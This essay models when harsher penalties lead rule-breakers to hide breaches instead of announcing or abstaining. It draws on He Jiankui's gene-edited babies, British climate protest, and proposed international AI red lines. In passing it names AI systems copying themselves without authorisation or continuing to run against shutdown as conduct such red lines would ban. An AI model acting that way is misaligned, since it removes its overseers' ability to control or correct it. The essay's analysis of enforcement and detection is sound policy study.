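# How harsher penalties can turn open rule-breakers into hidden ones, and what this means for AI red lines

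## Breaches that announce themselves, and the argument that punishment ends them

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from embryos whose DNA he had edited, against a strong international consensus that nobody should do this yet. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely recounts in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (2019) that several of He Jiankui's colleagues had known or suspected what he was doing but told no one. The main evidence against He Jiankui therefore came from his own disclosures.

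Most prohibitions need inspectors, auditors, police or informers to find breaches. A few kinds of breach come to light without them because the violator wants an audience. According to one argument, this cannot last, because violators speak up only while they expect little punishment. If the punishment became serious, a rational violator would stop announcing breaches and might continue in secret. Lawmakers who toughened such a rule would then know less about who breaks it than before. The argument applies well beyond embryo editing, and it is now relevant to AI, where campaigners want governments to ban certain systems and uses outright and penalize violations.

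### Which breaches reveal themselves

A self-revealing breach is a violation that becomes known because the violator announces it, without inspection or informers. The motive is usually an announcement gain, a benefit the violator gets only if others know of the act, such as scientific priority, fame, customers or investors. Greely's interpretation is that He Jiankui expected to be welcomed as a hero, or at least as a pioneer.

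A hidden gain is what a violator gets from the act even if nobody learns of it. An athlete who takes a banned drug runs faster whether or not anyone knows, though they keep the medal only if the drug use stays secret. The same act can bring both a hidden gain and an announcement gain. A company that trained a forbidden AI model might show it off to investors and also secretly use it for its own research. Much of what follows depends on how large the hidden gain is compared with the announcement gain.

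A breach is self-revealing when the violator freely decides to disclose it before anyone has detected it. A heavier penalty might reverse that decision. An above-ground nuclear explosion does not qualify, because it is detectable whatever the responsible government says, and no penalty will change that. Breaches exposed by someone else do not qualify either. The South Korean researcher Hwang Woo-Suk widely publicised his claim to have cloned human embryos, but his breach was fabricating the result, which he had every reason to hide and which was discovered in late 2005. Confessions under pressure are also excluded. A bookkeeper who admits to theft after auditors have opened the ledgers does supply evidence, but only after detection.

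Self-reporting, like announcing a breach, is voluntary, but the violator reports the breach to an authority, usually in return for a lighter penalty. Where the law promises a reduced penalty or none to those who report promptly and meet set conditions, lawyers call the promise a safe harbour. Unlike announcers, who want the public to know, self-reporters would often prefer that the public never heard, and they speak because staying silent seems likely to turn out worse for them.

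### What "harsher sanctions" can mean

People who call for harsher sanctions may have any of three changes in mind, and the changes need not go together.

One is severity, the size of the penalty once a court or regulator imposes it. Another is the chance that anyone will impose it at all. Multiplied together, these give the expected penalty, with the chance taken as the violator sees it:

expected penalty = severity × perceived chance of punishment

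If a company thinks it has a 1 percent chance of paying a $10 million fine, its expected penalty is $100,000. If it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of paying a $1 million fine, its expected penalty is $500,000, which is five times as much even though the fine is smaller.

The remaining change is in what potential violators believe. A parliament can pass a statute and staff an inspectorate, but if people think nobody will ever prosecute, the penalty they expect stays close to zero. It is hard to say what penalty He Jiankui could have expected in 2018. A few months after his announcement, Greely listed the places where such work was already illegal and included China with the qualification "now apparently". So a country can have a prohibition, and fairly wide agreement behind it, without a threat that violators take seriously. In this argument, punishment is credible only if violators themselves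 believe the expected penalty is high, and a larger statutory penalty does not guarantee that.

Violators can also change their own chance of being punished. Detection avoidance is the effort or money a violator spends to lower the chance of being caught, on things such as encrypted records, loyal staff or a laboratory abroad. Announcing a breach raises that chance, because it tells the authorities both who broke the rule and how. A person who announces faces an expected penalty close to the full one if the authorities are willing to act, while a person who hides faces only a fraction of it. Harsher penalties therefore raise the expected penalty for announcing much more than for hiding.

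### AI red lines and the campaign for them

An AI red line is a prohibition on a specific AI behaviour or use that its authors intend to hold without exceptions. The best-known attempt to get governments to adopt such prohibitions is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Senior staff of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

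The signatories ask governments for an international agreement on red lines that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. They leave the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats but offer examples. Some concern what people do with AI, such as handing nuclear launch authority to a machine or using AI for mass surveillance. Others concern what AI systems do or can do, such as copying themselves without human authorisation, or continuing to run when humans have lost control and want to switch them off.

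The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others contributed, expects governments to police uses of AI mainly by punishing violations afterwards, as they do with other human conduct. For the behaviour of AI systems, it recommends adding checks before release. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, goes further, arguing that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control, so developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines. The post also concedes that the makers of many current large language models, the systems behind chatbots, probably could not supply such proof. A strict version of the rule would therefore forbid products that companies are eager to sell.

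In either group, the argument is about violators that are people, companies or states. An AI model that copies itself to another server doesn't gain fame from doing so. The developer that built or released the model may want to impress investors and avoid penalties, and the developer decides whether to tell the outside world about the copy.

The campaign proposes enforcement at three levels. A binding treaty would harmonise the rules, so that companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would license advanced systems, require safety audits and impose "severe penalties" for violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would independently check that systems comply. The campaign therefore wants both inspection and punishment, but it does not discuss whether punishment might make inspection harder. The World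 Economic Forum piece warns that overly punitive measures could harm innovation, but it does not mention concealment. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, put more weight on visibility. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* calls for governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that they can see the most advanced systems within their borders. Registration only reveals the training runs that developers report honestly, so someone would still have to find the rest.

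As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the campaign asked for, though several had moved towards parts of it. In September, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, signed a statement asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement is non-binding and specifies no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). France then hosted its own declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies backed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed on no shared limits to risk, and CeSIA, which helps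 to run the red lines campaign, complained that the text is too weak. The French communiqué contained neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Actual prohibitions fared worse. Lethal autonomous weapons are one of the campaign's own examples, and states already had a treaty forum for them in the UN convention on conventional weapons, where nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly. But the convention works by consensus. At its November conference in Geneva, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the states settled for elaborating "an instrument" whose legal status remains open. They gave themselves two more years for it, Mother Jones reported in *We Like War Too Much to Agree on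 Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. That comes close to a red line between the two leading AI powers, but the public knows of it from a television interview with the US Treasury Secretary. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains it, so an inspector would have no text to check anyone's conduct against.

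On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). If governments meet that schedule, they will finish about a year after the campaign's deadline.

None of these international texts sets penalties for developers, although some national and regional prohibitions exist. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans public social scoring. For international red lines, the argument that punishment leads to hiding is therefore a prediction about rules that governments have not yet written. They could still write them with this problem in mind.

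### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Some violators gain from publicity: they win something only if others learn of the breach.
2. Announcing a breach raises the chance of punishment.
3. Once punishment is credible, the cost of that higher chance exceeds the gain from announcing.
4. The violator then hides the breach instead of abstaining from it.
5. So a rule whose enforcers rely on announcements loses its means of detection as it gains force.

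A single clear case is enough to establish premise 1. Premise 2 seems safe wherever a breach would be hard to detect without an announcement, and He Jiankui's would have been very hard to detect. Greely names seven scientists and ethicists who had talked with He Jiankui about editing human embryos, and all of them kept quiet. Premise 2 would fail for a breach that inspectors were about to find anyway, because they would learn nothing new from the announcement.

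Premise 3 is a claim about sizes. Greely wants it to come true, writing that no ambitious scientist should see such an experiment as "anything but a suicidal career move". Whether it does depends on how much a given violator values fame and how seriously he takes the threat. Working out the exact conditions takes some simple algebra.

Premise 5 follows from the others only if announcements were the main way enforcers learned of breaches. Greely seems to recognize that they should not be. Alongside deterrence, he proposes requiring scientists to report colleagues' dangerous or illegal research and creating bodies to receive the reports, though he admits he is unsure of the details and wonders who would want the job of sifting the reports. If such a duty worked, the authorities would still hear about breaches after violators stopped announcing them. The argument therefore counts most against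 rules that introduce penalties before inspectors and informers are in place.

The remaining premise, premise 4, says that violators hide when they could abstain. It most needs testing because the argument is alarming only if it is true. If a tougher law makes people abstain, as penalties are meant to, the drop in visible violations is good news, but if they hide instead, the harm continues and the authorities can no longer see it.

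Premise 4 is also in tension with premise 1, because the better an example fits premise 1, the less obviously it supports premise 4. If a violator wants only fame, hiding the act would leave him with all the labour and some of the risk but no reward, so a threat that stops him from announcing it should also stop him from doing it. A violator would go ahead in secret only if he also expected a hidden gain large enough to justify the act by itself, or hoped to announce it later, when the law had softened or the result had become too impressive to punish.

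Instead of hiding or stopping, a violator may move to a country without the rule and keep announcing what it does from there. The red lines campaign expects companies to evade rules this way if there is no treaty.

A fall in announced breaches is also hard to interpret. Suppose ten laboratories a year announce a forbidden experiment, the government introduces prison sentences, and the next year nobody announces one. All ten laboratories may have stopped, all ten may have continued in secret, or some may have done each, and the count of announcements would be zero in every case. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a field where somebody finds breaches by other means, or where hidden breaches come to light years later.

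## When a violator announces, hides or abstains

Some violators respond to a heavier penalty by stopping, while others continue but stop talking about it. A small home-made model with invented numbers can illustrate the difference. It is not a result from the research literature, but it starts from a standard assumption in the economics of law enforcement. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) describes this assumption, which is that people break a rule if they gain more from doing so than they expect to lose through punishment. In the model, violators also decide whether to tell anyone.

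It has six quantities:

- V is the hidden gain.
- A is the announcement gain.
- c is the cost of hiding.
- S is the severity of the penalty.
- r is the chance of punishment for a violator who announces.
- q is the chance of punishment for a violator who hides, and it is smaller than r.

The gains, the cost and the penalty share one unit, which can be money or anything else the violator cares about. Both chances are chances as the violator sees them. The three options then have these payoffs:

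- announce: V + A − rS
- hide: V − c − qS
- abstain: 0

### Two thresholds

Take a violator who will commit the breach and only has to choose between announcing and hiding. Hiding pays better when

V − c − qS > V + A − rS

V appears on both sides and cancels out, because the violator gets the hidden gain either way. Collecting the terms with S gives (r − q)S > A + c, and dividing by r − q gives

S > (A + c)/(r − q)

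This is the silencing threshold. Above it, the extra expected penalty for announcing a violation outweighs the gain from announcing it plus the burden of hiding it.

Hiding stops being worthwhile when V − c − qS falls below zero, which happens when

S > (V − c)/q

This is the stopping threshold. The announcement gain plays no part in it, since a violator in hiding has already given that up.

A penalty can drive a violator into hiding only if the silencing threshold is lower than the stopping threshold. After some rearranging, that condition becomes

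(V − c)/(V + A) > q/r

The left side of the inequality is the share of the total gain that remains if the violator hides, and the right side is the share of the risk that remains. Some penalty will make this violator hide if, and only if, hiding preserves a larger share of the gain than of the risk. Otherwise the violator keeps announcing until the expected penalty equals the whole gain, at S = (V + A)/r, and then abstains. Premise 4 of the argument, that punished violators hide when they could abstain, is therefore true only of violators for whom the inequality holds.

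*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) contains the published model closest to this one. Its offenders can report themselves for a reduced penalty, and they do so whenever that penalty is no larger than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. They report themselves out of fear, and none of them gains from publicity. A heavier full penalty therefore makes self-reporting more attractive in Kaplow and Shavell's model, as long as the reduced penalty stays the same, but makes announcing less attractive in this one.

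### Recognition-seekers and performance-seekers

A recognition-seeker is a violator who gains mainly from other people knowing about the act, while a performance-seeker gains mainly from the act itself. He Jiankui was a recognition-seeker if he expected a hero's welcome. An athlete who takes a banned drug is a performance-seeker.

Suppose that punishment is certain for anyone who announces (r = 1), that a violator in hiding has a 20 percent chance of punishment (q = 0.2), and that hiding costs 1. Give the recognition-seeker V = 1 and A = 9, and the performance-seeker V = 10 and A = 1. Their payoffs at four levels of severity are:

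| Severity | Recognition-seeker: announce / hide | Best choice | Performance-seeker: announce / hide | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 / −0.4 | announce | 9 / 8.6 | announce |
| 5 | 5 / −1 | announce | 6 / 8 | hide |
| 20 | −10 / −4 | abstain | −9 / 5 | hide |
| 50 | −40 / −10 | abstain | −39 / −1 | abstain |

The recognition-seeker never hides, because hiding would subtract 1 from a gain of only 1 and still carry a risk of punishment. This violator announces up to a severity of (1 + 9)/1 = 10 and abstains beyond that, as lawmakers intend. The performance-seeker switches from announcing to hiding at (1 + 1)/(1 − 0.2) = 2.5 and abstains only above (10 − 1)/0.2 = 45. Lawmakers can therefore make the penalty eighteen times as heavy, from 2.5 to 45, without preventing any of this violator's breaches.

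Most real violators probably want both the gain they can get in hiding (V) and the gain from announcing (A). If the total gain stays at 10, there are penalties at which a violator will hide whenever V exceeds 3. For example, a scientist who cares most about fame, with V = 4 and A = 6, would announce at penalties up to 8.75, hide at penalties between 8.75 and 15, and abstain above that. So premises 1 and 4 can both be true of one person, though only within a fairly narrow band of penalties.

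More inspection narrows the range of fines that lead the performance-seeker to hide. If q rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the silencing threshold goes up from 2.5 to 5, because hiding offers less protection, and the stopping threshold falls from 45 to 15. At a q of about 0.82, the two thresholds meet at 11 and no fine leads to hiding. Raising the fine alone may never stop the violation, since nobody can pay more than they own. If the performance-seeker owns 30, no fine can reach the stopping threshold of 45, so inspectors would have to raise q above 0.3 before any fine could work.

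This complicates a well-known piece of economic advice. Inspection costs money and fines cost society little, so a government can save by fining more and inspecting less. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance of detection deters as well as a $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance, because both carry an expected fine of $1,000. (They add that the advice weakens when people dislike risk.) But the two policies are equivalent only for violators who hide. Someone who announces a violation is sure to be punished, and would pay $4,000 under one policy and $10,000 under the other. The cheaper policy therefore deters hidden breaches no better, and it gives those who would announce a much stronger reason to hide.

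### Misjudged odds

Violators can badly misjudge their chances of getting caught. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, says that offenders often act on impulse and that their estimates of those chances depend heavily on their own experience. Apel's review *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* reports that people know the legal penalties imperfectly but do respond to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that matters to them personally.

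In the model, errors about q, the chance of detection, move the stopping threshold. A performance-seeker who thinks q is 10 percent when it is 20 will continue in secret up to a severity of 90, twice the correct figure. Errors about r, the risk of going public, affect announcers. A recognition-seeker who thinks r is only 10 percent will announce at any severity below 100, and may be punished unexpectedly. Others also learn from the first such case. Polinsky and Shavell consider a delay of a year or more before people realize that enforcement has changed, so announcements might continue for a while under a new law and then stop quickly after one conspicuous prosecution.

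The model also treats severity and probability as interchangeable for a violator in hiding, so halving q and doubling S changes nothing. Research on deterrence doesn't support that. A review from NSI (2024), an American research company, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin narrows the first factor to the certainty of being caught, and concludes that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence, possibly none. If a doubled sentence seems much less than twice as bad to violators, lawmakers who rely on severity will need far more of it to reach the stopping threshold than the model predicts. However, Nagin's evidence is mostly about ordinary crime, and a laboratory or company that plans a breach over many months with legal advice is likely to calculate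 more carefully than a car thief.

Nagin's explanation for why certainty matters so much is that arrest brings censure from friends and family and a loss of social and economic standing, however light the sentence. Suppose a violator who is exposed suffers social losses equivalent to a legal penalty of 5. All the thresholds for the legal penalty then fall by 5. The performance-seeker's silencing threshold drops from 2.5 to below zero, so this violator hides even when there is no legal penalty. Where colleagues strongly disapprove of an act, performance-seekers may have stopped announcing it long before a parliament considers a penalty, in which case a new penalty would have no announcements of theirs left to suppress.

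Attitudes to risk also affect when violators hide. With r = 1, announcing leads to a certain penalty and hiding is a gamble, so a violator who dislikes gambles will start hiding later and stop sooner than the thresholds indicate. Prison may have the opposite effect. Polinsky and Shavell think it plausible that the first years in prison are the worst, because of the stigma and because people discount the distant future. A small chance of a very long sentence would then frighten people less than its expected length implies, and the hiding range would be wider. Violators can also spend more on hiding as the penalty grows, which lowers q and widens the range further.

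### Violators who accept punishment, or expect the rule to change

Some violators use punishment to gain publicity. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and threw soup at a famous painting, required its activists to wait for the police after an action. According to the BBC's *Just Stop Oil was policed to extinction*, leaders such as Roger Hallam regarded visible punishment as a key part of the publicity. In the model, A therefore grows with S. If each unit of punishment produces 0.8 units of publicity, the payoff from announcing falls by only 0.2 for each unit of severity. When q = 0.2, the payoff from hiding falls at the same rate, so a harsher penalty would never make such an activist switch to hiding.

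In Britain, a 2022 act made it a statutory offence to cause a public nuisance intentionally or recklessly, a 2023 act added offences such as locking oneself to objects, and courts began to send activists to prison for years. Just Stop Oil held its last protest in 2025. Officially, the group said it had won, since the government had adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licences. Privately, members told the BBC that the new police powers had made it almost impossible for groups like theirs to operate. A few activists went underground. Over the preceding year, a group called Shut the System had smashed windows, glued locks and attacked fibre optic cables at finance and insurance companies. Its spokesperson told the BBC that activists "are forced into a position where we have to go underground". Other activists turned to lawful campaigning.

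Most campaigners seem not to have gone underground. Graeme Hayes, a political sociologist at Aston University who has studied British environmental protest for decades, expects only a tiny minority to join clandestine actions, because the movement is deeply committed to non-violence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Don’t More Climate Activists Turn to Sabotage?* (2025) likewise finds sabotage rare, even though several European democracies punish climate activists harshly. It allows, however, that repression of peaceful protest may lead some to conclude that masked sabotage at night is their only remaining option. So in a movement full of people who break the law out of conviction, only a small part hid after penalties rose. One reason is that many of these activists valued being seen to take responsibility, which they could not do in hiding.

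Even Shut the System still sought some publicity. It published a manifesto and claimed credit for an attack in London under its group name, according to Mother Jones' *As Europe Criminalizes Environmental Protest, Some Activists Turn to Sabotage*. The model lacks this fourth option, in which violators announce the act but hide who did it. This option suits people who want attention for a cause, but it is nearly useless to a scientist who wants credit for being first or a company that wants investors, because they need their own name on the achievement.

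Armed groups face a related choice, since claiming an attack wins attention but invites reprisals. They are most likely to claim one when they want publicity and expect limited retaliation, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), which is roughly what the model predicts. The share of terrorist attacks that somebody claimed fell from 61 percent in the 1970s to 14.5 percent between the late 1990s and 2004, according to a summary of research from American University (2014). Harsher retaliation could explain the decline, but so could a change in which groups carry out attacks and what they want.

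Companies sometimes break a rule openly because they expect to outlast it. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes businesses, such as Uber and Airbnb, for which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. These firms operate in legal grey areas, mobilise their users politically and try to grow "too big to ban". In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2017), Pollman and Barry add that well-funded, scalable and well-connected start-ups have the best chance of success, especially against state and local laws.

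For these firms, publicity lowers the chance of punishment because every new customer could become an ally against the regulator. That undermines the assumption that r is much larger than q. If r falls from 1 to 0.3 while q stays at 0.2, the performance-seeker announces up to a severity of 20 instead of 2.5. If r falls to 0.2, this violator never hides and announces up to a severity of 55. Premise 2, that announcing raises the chance of punishment, is false for a company in this position. Lawmakers would still learn about its breaches but would have trouble acting on them.

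### Plans, finished acts and credit that can wait

He Jiankui announced a finished act, whereas the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan in 2019 to edit embryos. Someone who reveals a plan gives the authorities a chance to prevent it, and so risks losing the hidden gain and most of the announcement gain. After the act, the hidden gain is safe, and the only deterrent to speaking is the extra risk of punishment. Some violators will therefore keep quiet beforehand and talk afterwards. Just Stop Oil routinely kept its actions secret until they began.

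The announcement of a plan is also more useful to the authorities, who can still stop it. It can help the would-be violator find out how serious the threat is. If officials protest loudly, the violator can drop the plan and lose little, provided that planning is not itself an offence. British law removed that condition for some protests by letting prosecutors charge activists with conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. ABC News' *British climate protesters who plotted highway shutdown given record harsh prison sentences* describes five activists who received up to five years for planning to block the motorway around London. Punishing plans may well prevent some of them, but it also gives everyone who still has a plan a good reason to keep it secret.

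A violator who wants recognition can sometimes hide first and claim it later. On 8 March 1971 eight people burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the press documents that exposed the bureau's spying on antiwar and civil rights activists. They had vowed to keep silent until the statute of limitations ran out, according to WHYY's *How to break into the FBI*. It ran out in 1976, and some of the burglars named themselves in January 2014, as the Los Angeles Times' *Activists open up about 1971 FBI burglary* (2014) reports.

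If violators can hide now and announce once the penalty has lapsed, recognition-seekers may hide too. Let d be the share of the announcement gain that remains after the wait. Hiding first and announcing later yields V − c − qS + dA, where q now covers the whole period until it is safe to speak. With d = 0.5, the recognition-seeker who never hid before would announce at once up to a severity of about 6.9, hide and wait between 6.9 and 22.5, and abstain above that. Even with d = 0.25, there is a small range of severities in which the recognition-seeker would hide.

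How much credit survives depends on the field. In a scientific race d may be close to zero, since a rival can publish first and take the priority. It is higher for someone who expects history to vindicate them. The Media burglars show that people can keep such a secret for decades, but they are weak evidence that people do so to claim credit later. They stayed silent for 38 years after they could have spoken safely, which suggests they were not waiting for recognition, and their main purpose was to get the documents out, which did not require their names. Still, a lawmaker who wants recognition-seekers to abstain has a reason to set a long limitation period, or to start it only when someone discovers the breach.

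### Why silence is hard to read

Suppose five of the ten laboratories that stopped announcing a forbidden experiment after the law got tougher are recognition-seekers and five are performance-seekers, with the numbers used above. When the penalty rises from 2 to 20, the recognition-seekers stop and the performance-seekers hide. Inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding each hidden experiment, so on average they will find one. The count of known breaches will then fall from ten to one, or 90 percent, although the actual number falls only from ten to five, or 50 percent.

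Knowing what the violators wanted would help, but motives are hard to observe and violators' accounts of them are unreliable, as Just Stop Oil's differing public and private explanations for disbanding show.

Random inspection gives the clearest evidence of whether silent violators have stopped or are hiding. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority examines people with a fixed probability, whether or not it suspects them, and every examination reveals the truth. Real inspections are less reliable, but a random sample still allows an estimate of the total. If inspectors pick a fifth of all laboratories by lot and find four breaches, the total is probably near twenty. Tips and investigations can't support such an estimate, because they mostly lead to violators who were careless or unlucky. Inspectors could also increase their visits without warning while the penalty stays the same. The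 extra visits will find nothing if the silent laboratories have stopped, but if they are hiding, discoveries should jump before they have time to adapt.

A lower arrest rate doesn't prove that people are committing fewer crimes. Nagin discusses a study by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok of California's "three strikes" law, which imposes a very long sentence for a third serious felony. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with one, and Helland and Tabarrok attributed the difference to the threatened sentence. But arrests measure only crimes that the police solved. If some people with two strikes committed just as many crimes but took more care not to get caught, their arrest rate would also fall.

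Surveys avoid this problem if people trust that their answers will stay confidential. Randi Hjalmarsson used a large survey of young Americans to study what changes when they become old enough to be tried in adult courts. Young men estimated their chance of going to jail for car theft as 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached that age, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they admitted to. An anonymous survey of laboratory staff or company engineers could ask similar questions about a prohibited experiment, though very few people might have anything to admit.

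Some acts can be detected even when the people responsible stay hidden. Researchers could measure the fall in the share of terrorist attacks that were claimed only because they also knew about the unclaimed ones. Smashed windows and cut cables come to light too, so the rarity of climate sabotage in Britain is fairly good evidence that most activists did not go underground, although the police may mistake some sabotage for ordinary vandalism. Elsewhere the record is harder to interpret. The Carnegie Endowment notes that recorded sabotage and obstruction are concentrated in rich countries. It contrasts British activists who got community service for spray-painting an insurer's offices over an oil pipeline with a Ugandan campaigner against the same pipeline, whom soldiers allegedly abducted and beat. Fear could explain why poorer countries have few recorded cases, but activists there also tend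 to have less time and money for direct action.

A forbidden experiment on embryos in a dish, or a forbidden training run on a company's own computers, may leave no visible evidence. The truth might then come out only when someone involved decides to talk, perhaps after the penalty has lapsed, and even then the account is likely to be incomplete. When the Media burglars came forward after almost 43 years, three of the eight still did not give their names.

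## Embryo editing: a breach that pays through recognition

He Jiankui kept his experiment secret for much longer than he talked about it, although he is usually cited as a rule-breaker who announces what he did. Investigators dated the start of the project to June 2016, and the public first heard of it on 26 November 2018. The legal penalties he risked during that time were very light, so fear of punishment poorly explains his secrecy.

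### The penalty he could expect

Two sets of Chinese rules already forbade what he was planning, according to the Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018). The science and health ministries' 2003 ethics guidelines let researchers edit human embryos and keep them alive for up to 14 days, but prohibited implanting them in a womb. The guidelines contained no penalties, and the health ministry's 2001 measures on assisted reproduction contained only small ones. A clinic that broke the measures risked a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300), and the people responsible risked administrative punishment.

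The 2001 measures also mentioned criminal prosecution, but the Criminal Law had no specific offence of making gene-edited babies. Even after the scandal broke, a Chinese lawyer could only suggest that prosecutors might use a general offence such as illegal medical practice, which they later did. A scientist planning the experiment in 2016 could easily have concluded that the courts would not punish him.

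### What he hid, and from whom

He Jiankui wanted to edit the embryos of couples in which the man had HIV. The edit would disable CCR5, a gene whose protein HIV uses to enter cells. *Making sense of it all* quotes the findings of investigators in Guangdong province, who concluded that he used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so his team had healthy people take the men's blood tests. The investigators released no supporting documents, and he admitted nothing at the time, but he and two colleagues later pleaded guilty, according to *Human genome editing*.

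He also misled other scientists, mostly by leaving things out. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) describes a small meeting in California in January 2017 at which He Jiankui called it "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before solving the safety problems. Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethics approval to do it. That July, a month after explaining the experiment to the first couples, he told a conference in New York that a single failure could kill the whole field, but he didn't mention the trial. In January 2018 he consulted two Stanford academics, who thought he was still planning the experiment. He had already transferred one edited embryo, without success. One of the academics, the paediatric oncologist Matthew Porteus, spent at least half an hour telling him why the idea was wrong and believed he had persuaded He to drop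 it.

Other people knew much more. He Jiankui's publicist, Ryan Ferrell, has counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected before the news broke. In April 2018, He Jiankui told several scientists connected with his DNA-sequencing company that a woman was pregnant. One of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, questioned the medical case for the experiment and asked not to "be kept in the loop". Some of the others also objected, but only in private.

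Some officials may also have known. Before the announcement, He Jiankui texted that he had discussed its timing with a "Mayor Xie", whom two people close to him identified as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. The Harvard geneticist George Church finds it inconceivable that the Chinese government was surprised, though he offers no direct evidence. If officials knew and let the work continue, He Jiankui had even less reason to expect punishment.

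### An announcement ahead of schedule

According to Cohen, the twins were born in October 2018. Ferrell, who had moved to Shenzhen to manage the publicity, wanted to release a scientific paper and an exclusive Associated Press story together, a month or two after an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. He Jiankui preferred a date around 20 November, before the summit. One of his former supervisors tried to persuade him to wait until the paper was published.

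On 26 November, before He Jiankui had announced his work, MIT Technology Review revealed that a team in China was editing and implanting human embryos. Its reporter, Antonio Regalado, had found descriptions of the project in an official Chinese register of clinical trials, where He Jiankui had posted them without telling Ferrell. He Jiankui let the Associated Press report the births only after that story appeared, and he and Ferrell put five unfinished videos on YouTube. Two days later he presented his data in Hong Kong and disclosed that a second woman was pregnant.

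So he only partly revealed the breach himself. He made the register entry and would almost certainly have announced the births within weeks. But Regalado's reporting decided the timing, and if Regalado had found the entry a year earlier, the case would be an example of detection.

The risk of being stopped explains He Jiankui's long silence better than the risk of punishment does. A $4,300 fine for a clinic would deter few people, but an official who learned of the plan could have ended it, and with it any chance of being first. That reason for hiding exists even under a rule with no penalties. It disappeared once the twins were born, and because he expected little punishment, he felt free to claim the credit. The authorities therefore learned about the breach too late to prevent it. The second pregnancy was already under way when they ordered the team to stop work on 29 November, a date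 reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018).

He had hoped for recognition. His application for ethics approval compared the experiment to in vitro fertilization (IVF) and pointed out that IVF had won a Nobel Prize. He seems to have badly misjudged how people would react. Bill Efcavitch, a scientific adviser to his company, had warned him that the experiment could damage his career, and thought he was far more likely to be "demonized" than "lionized". Yet on the morning the story broke, he asked Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, whether he should mention the babies in his talk at all. At dinner that evening, he assured the summit's organisers that he had met all the criteria in the leading ethics reports. The case shows that a violator may announce what he did when he expects praise and little punishment,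 but not what the same man would have done if he had expected prison.

### A prison sentence, then a new crime

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum for a clinic under the 2001 measures. The charge was illegal medical practice, because he and his two co-defendants had no licence to practise medicine. One co-defendant received two years and the other eighteen months with probation, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. China Daily (2020) reported that He was also barred for life from research in the field.

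A year later China made the act itself a crime. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国刑法修正案（十一）* (2020), the eleventh amendment to the Criminal Law, took effect on 1 March 2021 and covers anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Offenders are fined and imprisoned, for up to three years if the circumstances are "serious" and for three to seven years if they are "especially serious". The amendment doesn't define either term.

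Penalties therefore rose sharply, but the chance of getting caught may not have. In *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (2026), the legal scholar Li Zhenkang notes that evidence of illegal editing is difficult to collect because the work is so specialised, and that several departments share responsibility for oversight, which can leave gaps. The government has since tried to tighten supervision. A regulation from China's State Council, *生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例* (2025), in force since 1 May 2026, makes health departments down to county level responsible for overseeing clinical research on new biomedical techniques that act on human cells or molecules.

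If another scientist considered repeating He Jiankui's experiment in China today only for fame, the new law should deter him unless he thought he could safely claim the credit later. Claiming credit later is more realistic here than for many other breaches, because an edited child carries the evidence for life. *In edit mode* (Loseva, 2019) points out that, judging by the slides He Jiankui showed in Hong Kong, neither twin seems to have the natural CCR5 mutation he was trying to copy. Their DNA could therefore probably support his claim decades from now. It could also help a prosecutor, but only one who already knew which children to test.

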